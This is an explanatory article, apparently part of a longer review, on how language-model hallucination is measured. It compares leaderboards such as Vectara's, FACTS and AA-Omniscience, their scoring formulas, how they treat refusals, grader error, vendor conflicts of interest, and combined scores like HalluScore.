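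When the context doesn't contain the answer, a model can reduce both errors by declining to answer, but it also gives up answers it would have got right. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models by asking each question with a context that supports an answer and with one that doesn't. Most models answered too often when the context was insufficient. Training on more examples of answering made this worse, while training on more examples of declining made models decline questions the context did answer.

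In Wind and colleagues' radiology results, the models gave on average about 39 correct answers and 17 wrong ones on the 56 questions with contexts judged irrelevant. Declining all 56 would have prevented the 17 wrong answers but also lost the 39 correct ones.

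## Public evaluations and combined scores

Most people see hallucination rates on public leaderboards, which run many models on the same prompts and rank the results. Some leaderboards compare the output with a supplied document to measure whether the source supports it. Others compare it with stored answers, which comes close to measuring whether it is true. Both kinds use labels such as "hallucination" and "factuality", so a reader has to check what the output was compared with to know which kind of error a score measures.

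### Leaderboards that supply a document

Vectara, which makes the HHEM detector, ranks models on summarisation. In late 2025 it moved to a new private set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. Vectara prompts each model to use only the article, infer nothing and keep the summary within 20% of the article's length. HHEM then scores each summary against its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

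Vectara's leaderboard checks summaries only against the source article, although Vectara introduces it as a measure of how often models produce factually incorrect information. If the 2020 passage about the Eiffel Tower were in the set, a summary that kept "324 m" should pass and one that updated it to "330 m" should fail.

At launch, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These models reason before they answer. Their rates may be higher because they draw conclusions the article doesn't state, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are right.

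Each summary gets a single verdict, so at the same error rate per claim, longer summaries are more likely to be flagged. If each claim has a 1% chance of lacking support and one unsupported claim is enough for a flag, about 10% of ten-claim summaries and about 18% of twenty-claim summaries will be flagged. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help readers judge whether a model is flagged often because it makes more errors per claim or because it writes longer summaries.

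The hallucination rate excludes refusals. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10 of 100 articles but declines five of those ten. Its rate falls from 10% to 5 in 95, or 5.3%. With an answer rate of 95%, it would still be eligible for Vectara's chart of the best 25 models, which excludes only models below 95%.

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 examples, penalises refusals more heavily. Each example has a document, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Judge models first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request, which should include most refusals. They then check whether the document supports the whole response. The score therefore covers both faults that make up relevance hallucination. If a model scores 70%, the other 30% of its responses may include some that followed the document exactly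 but failed to do what the user asked.

An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score at launch, 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges, and the best of 15 newer models scored 74.2%. The most likely cause of the drop is stricter judging.

### Leaderboards that test memory

The top F-score on SimpleQA Verified, the corrected set of short questions described earlier, was 55.6 when the benchmark was published in 2025. FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of the FACTS suite, uses a similar grading scheme on 2,104 questions. To build it, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown interest in and kept those with an answer in Wikipedia. They discarded every question that any of five open-weight models answered correctly, and three people checked each remaining question.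 Some reference answers include a range, so for the boiling point of triphosgene the grader accepts 203–206 °C.

Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each response three times, and the main score is the average share of correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 76.4%. Cheng and colleagues point out that guessing is the best strategy for raising this score. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.0% and GPT-5 scored 55.7%, but o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. o3 therefore answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 31% for GPT-5.

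Wikipedia is very likely in every model's training data, and the test excludes facts that change. Most wrong answers would therefore also count as hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' definition, which depends on the training data.

More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. Its test *AA-Omniscience* began in 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. It reports three figures:

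- accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly;
- hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals;
- net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100 where 0 means equal numbers of both.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score (54). If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, then accuracy A and hallucination rate H determine it:

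net score = A − H(1 − A).

This makes it possible to work out the figures missing from the published top three.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

About 22% of Fable's answers were false, even though its hallucination rate was 69%. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20/50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 70 right, still gets 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. Argon's rate was only 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half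 the questions correctly, because its net score is no higher than the 46 in third place.

A year earlier, when the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. The best net scores then were only slightly above 0, on an easier set of questions.

The next table shows how much the choice of formula matters. It applies each formula to the same invented model, which gives 60 good responses and 25 bad ones and declines 15 times.

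| Evaluation | Comparison text | Headline figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | supplied article | bad / (good + bad) | 29% |
| FACTS Grounding | supplied document and request | good / all | 60% |
| SimpleQA Verified | reference answer | F-score | 0.65 |
| FACTS Parametric | reference answer | good / all | 60% |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | reference answer | (good − bad) / all | 35 |
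| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | reference answer | bad / (bad + declined) | 63% |

Two of the six figures are called hallucination rates, and one is more than double the other for identical behaviour.

### Whether the two rankings agree

Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on FACTS Grounding and FACTS Parametric. The last column below is 100% minus the percentages of correct and declined answers, so it includes any answers on which the grader was undecided.

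| Model | Grounding score | Closed-book correct | Closed-book wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.7% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.5% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 28.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 35% |
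| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.2% | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.5% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 45% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.7% | 70% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.0% | 41% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.4% | 69% |

The rankings by grounding score and closed-book accuracy agree only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.28. With only 15 models, a correlation that low could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 ranks fourth on accuracy and second to last on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on grounding and ninth on accuracy, roughly as expected for a smaller model that follows documents well but has memorised less.

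Models can also be ranked by how few wrong answers they give, instead of by accuracy. This raises the correlation with grounding to about 0.43, which is still within the range of chance. GPT-5 mini moves from fourteenth place to first because it declined about two-thirds of the questions. It gave wrong answers to 16% of all questions, compared with 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, so someone who wanted only to avoid false statements would prefer GPT-5 mini, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis's formula would show a much larger gap, with about 20% for GPT-5 mini and 94% for Gemini 3 Pro, which almost never declined.

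Two tests of source support can also give different impressions of the same model. Gemini 3 Pro ranked fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding but was not in Vectara's top 25. These results are compatible because a model's rank depends on which other models are tested, and Vectara includes many small models that FACTS leaves out. Vectara's task, summarising an article, is also narrower than FACTS's task of answering a request about one.

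### Graders, vendors and the choice of questions

Every figure above depends on an automatic grader, and a grader's mistakes matter most for the best models. Suppose a detector catches 70% of unsupported summaries and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If a share p of a model's summaries really is unsupported, the published rate will be

0.70p + 0.03(1 − p).

A hypothetical detector catches 70% of the summaries that go beyond their article and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. A model that never went beyond its article would still have a published rate of 3%, and one that did so in 1% of summaries would have a rate of 3.7%. At a true rate of 10%, the published rate would be 9.7%, which is nearly right only because the missed cases and false alarms almost cancel out. With any detector of this kind, a gap of a point or two near the top of a leaderboard could come from a writing style that the detector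 tends to flag wrongly.

Vectara's researchers have acknowledged that current detectors have limitations, which Tamber, Bao and colleagues cite in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* as their reason for building another grader, FaithJudge. It receives examples of hallucinations that people have already marked in other models' responses to the same article, and it agrees with human judgments notably better than earlier automatic methods did. The 2025 leaderboard nevertheless uses the company's commercial version of HHEM. Vectara sells access to that detector and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. This commercial interest doesn't make the ranking wrong, but outsiders can't check the articles, which are private, or the commercial detector's verdicts on them.

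Google's position is different because it grades its own models against competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only grader of FACTS Parametric, came second on it, and wrote the first draft of the reference answers using web search. Cheng and colleagues repeated the grading with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 and got the same ranking, which is good evidence against bias in the grading. The choice of questions could still have affected the ranking, because a question was included only if Gemini could find an answer that Wikipedia supported. The suite's web search test is probably biased against Gemini, because its makers removed questions that a Gemini model could answer without searching.

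For the suite's questions about images, Cheng and colleagues also compared the grader's judgments with people's. When the grader flagged a response as contradicting the facts, it was right 63% of the time, and it found 78% of the real contradictions. Text alone may be easier to grade, but these results give some idea of how large the grading errors can be behind leaderboard scores reported to one decimal place.

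In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own to promote, replaced the grader for AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with GPT-5.6 Luna. It changed the graders of two other tests at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the effect as small, with most models moving by less than a point on its overall index. That index averages many tests, so an error on one test has to be large to show up in it.

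Leaked questions seem to be a smaller worry for this test. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. If models had memorised the public questions, they should have scored clearly higher on them.

The mix of questions limits what any of these rates can predict. In the set by Haas and colleagues, 18% of questions are about politics and 12% about sport, and 22% ask for a date. FACTS Parametric contains only questions that five models had failed. FACTS Grounding leaves out requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. Vectara's articles are split almost evenly between simple and complex, and models do worse on the complex ones. If a model failed on 4% of simple articles and 16% of complex ones, its published rate would be about 10%, but a company whose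 documents were 90% simple would see a rate of about 5%.

Nearly all of these tests don't penalize a model for repeating outdated information from a document. Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding treat the document as correct, while SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric exclude facts that change.

### Scores that combine the faults

A combined score can pool the faults, average them or multiply them, and each method obscures different information. Magesh, Surani and colleagues pooled them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study of AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They judged separately whether each answer was correct and whether its cited sources supported it, then counted an answer that failed either test as a hallucination. The tools' hallucination rates ranged from 17% to 33%.

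Combining the two errors makes sense for a lawyer, who can't safely file a false statement of law or a true one with a citation that doesn't support it. But a rate of 33% could consist entirely of false statements, entirely of bad citations, or of any mixture, and the remedies differ. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't support the claim by reading it, but reading a case that does support the claim won't reveal that a later court has overruled it, which is the legal equivalent of the 2020 passage.

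Artificial Analysis goes further in its version of Harvey's test of legal work. Judges compare each piece of work with the source documents, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is defensible for legal documents, but it gives a report with one such hallucination the same score as a report that is useless throughout.

Averaging lets strong results offset weak ones. The FACTS Score is the plain average of four tests: grounding, closed-book questions, questions about images, and questions that need web search. GPT-4.1 scored 50.5 overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.4, but Gemini led on grounding, 69.9 to 45.6, and GPT-4.1 led on closed-book questions, 51.5 to 30.7. Of the two, Gemini is clearly the better choice for a company that wants answers from its own manuals, but the combined scores don't show this. Cheng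 and colleagues defend the average as a convenient way to compare models, and they recommend the separate results for the fullest picture.

An average also sets how much improvement on one fault makes up for a decline on another, usually without anyone noticing. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, makes up 5%. One point of accuracy therefore counts as much as two points of non-hallucination. At the estimated figures above, these two components add about 10.3 points to Gemini 4 Carbon's index score and about 8.4 to Claude Fable 5.1's.

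Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, multiplies the components instead. The result, which shares the name HalluScore with the unrelated Arabic benchmark, is

HalluScore = (1 − e)^0.4 × s^0.3 × (1 − u)^0.3.

Here e is the share of claims that contradict verified facts, and u is the share that nobody can trace to the context or to retrieved evidence. The middle term, s, is the average cosine similarity between the sentences of the response. Cherif argues that a full assessment has to cover several dimensions, and that multiplication stops a high score on one from masking a low score on another. The second point is sound, because a response in which every claim was false would score 0, whereas a weighted average with the same weights could still be as high as 0.6.

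Multiplying the terms still sets an exchange rate between untraceable and false claims. If two systems have equal s, and system A makes no false claims but 30% of its claims are untraceable, its factor is 0.7^0.3, or 0.90. If every claim in system B is traceable but 23.5% are false, its factor is 0.765^0.4, also 0.90. The formula rates the two systems as equally good, but few readers of an encyclopaedia would agree, since nearly a quarter of B's claims are false.

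The similarity term is harder to defend because it compares the response's sentences only with each other, so it measures neither source support nor truth. A response that repeated the false claim "The Eiffel Tower is 350 m tall" five times would get a perfect 1, and a one-sentence response has no pairs to compare. If more varied content lowers a response's average similarity from 0.8 to 0.6, its score drops as much as it would if 19% of its claims were false.

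The weights have no clear basis either. Cherif says that factual errors get the highest weight because they are the most useful to act on, but also that the weights balance the three components equally. The score's correlation with automatic measures of quality was 0.103, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 1% of the variation in quality. Cherif accepts that this limits the score's use on its own. The outputs came from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A judge model and a retrieval-based checker could barely distinguish the correct outputs from the hallucinated ones, so the shares e and u would be hard to measure reliably.

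The right weights depend on the user, so better validation wouldn't settle them. Someone with reliable documents mainly wants to avoid claims that the documents don't support, while someone without them mainly wants to avoid false claims and may accept a true one that can't be traced to a source. The table uses Cherif's formula, keeps the weight on similarity at 0.3, and varies only how the remaining 0.7 is divided.

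| Weights on false and untraceable claims | System A: 30% untraceable | System B: 23.5% false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.3 (Cherif) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.6 (trusts the documents) | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 (does not rely on documents) | 0.96 | 0.85 |

The case for a single number is that someone has to choose one system, and that many tasks, such as analysing a financial report, need both source support and general knowledge. A single number also discourages developers from improving one figure at the expense of another. Bang and colleagues want a separate benchmark for each fault, because the remedies differ and a developer has to know which fault to repair. A buyer can combine the separate error rates into one score, with weights that suit the job, but only if the publisher reports those rates, because nobody can recover them from the 0.90.
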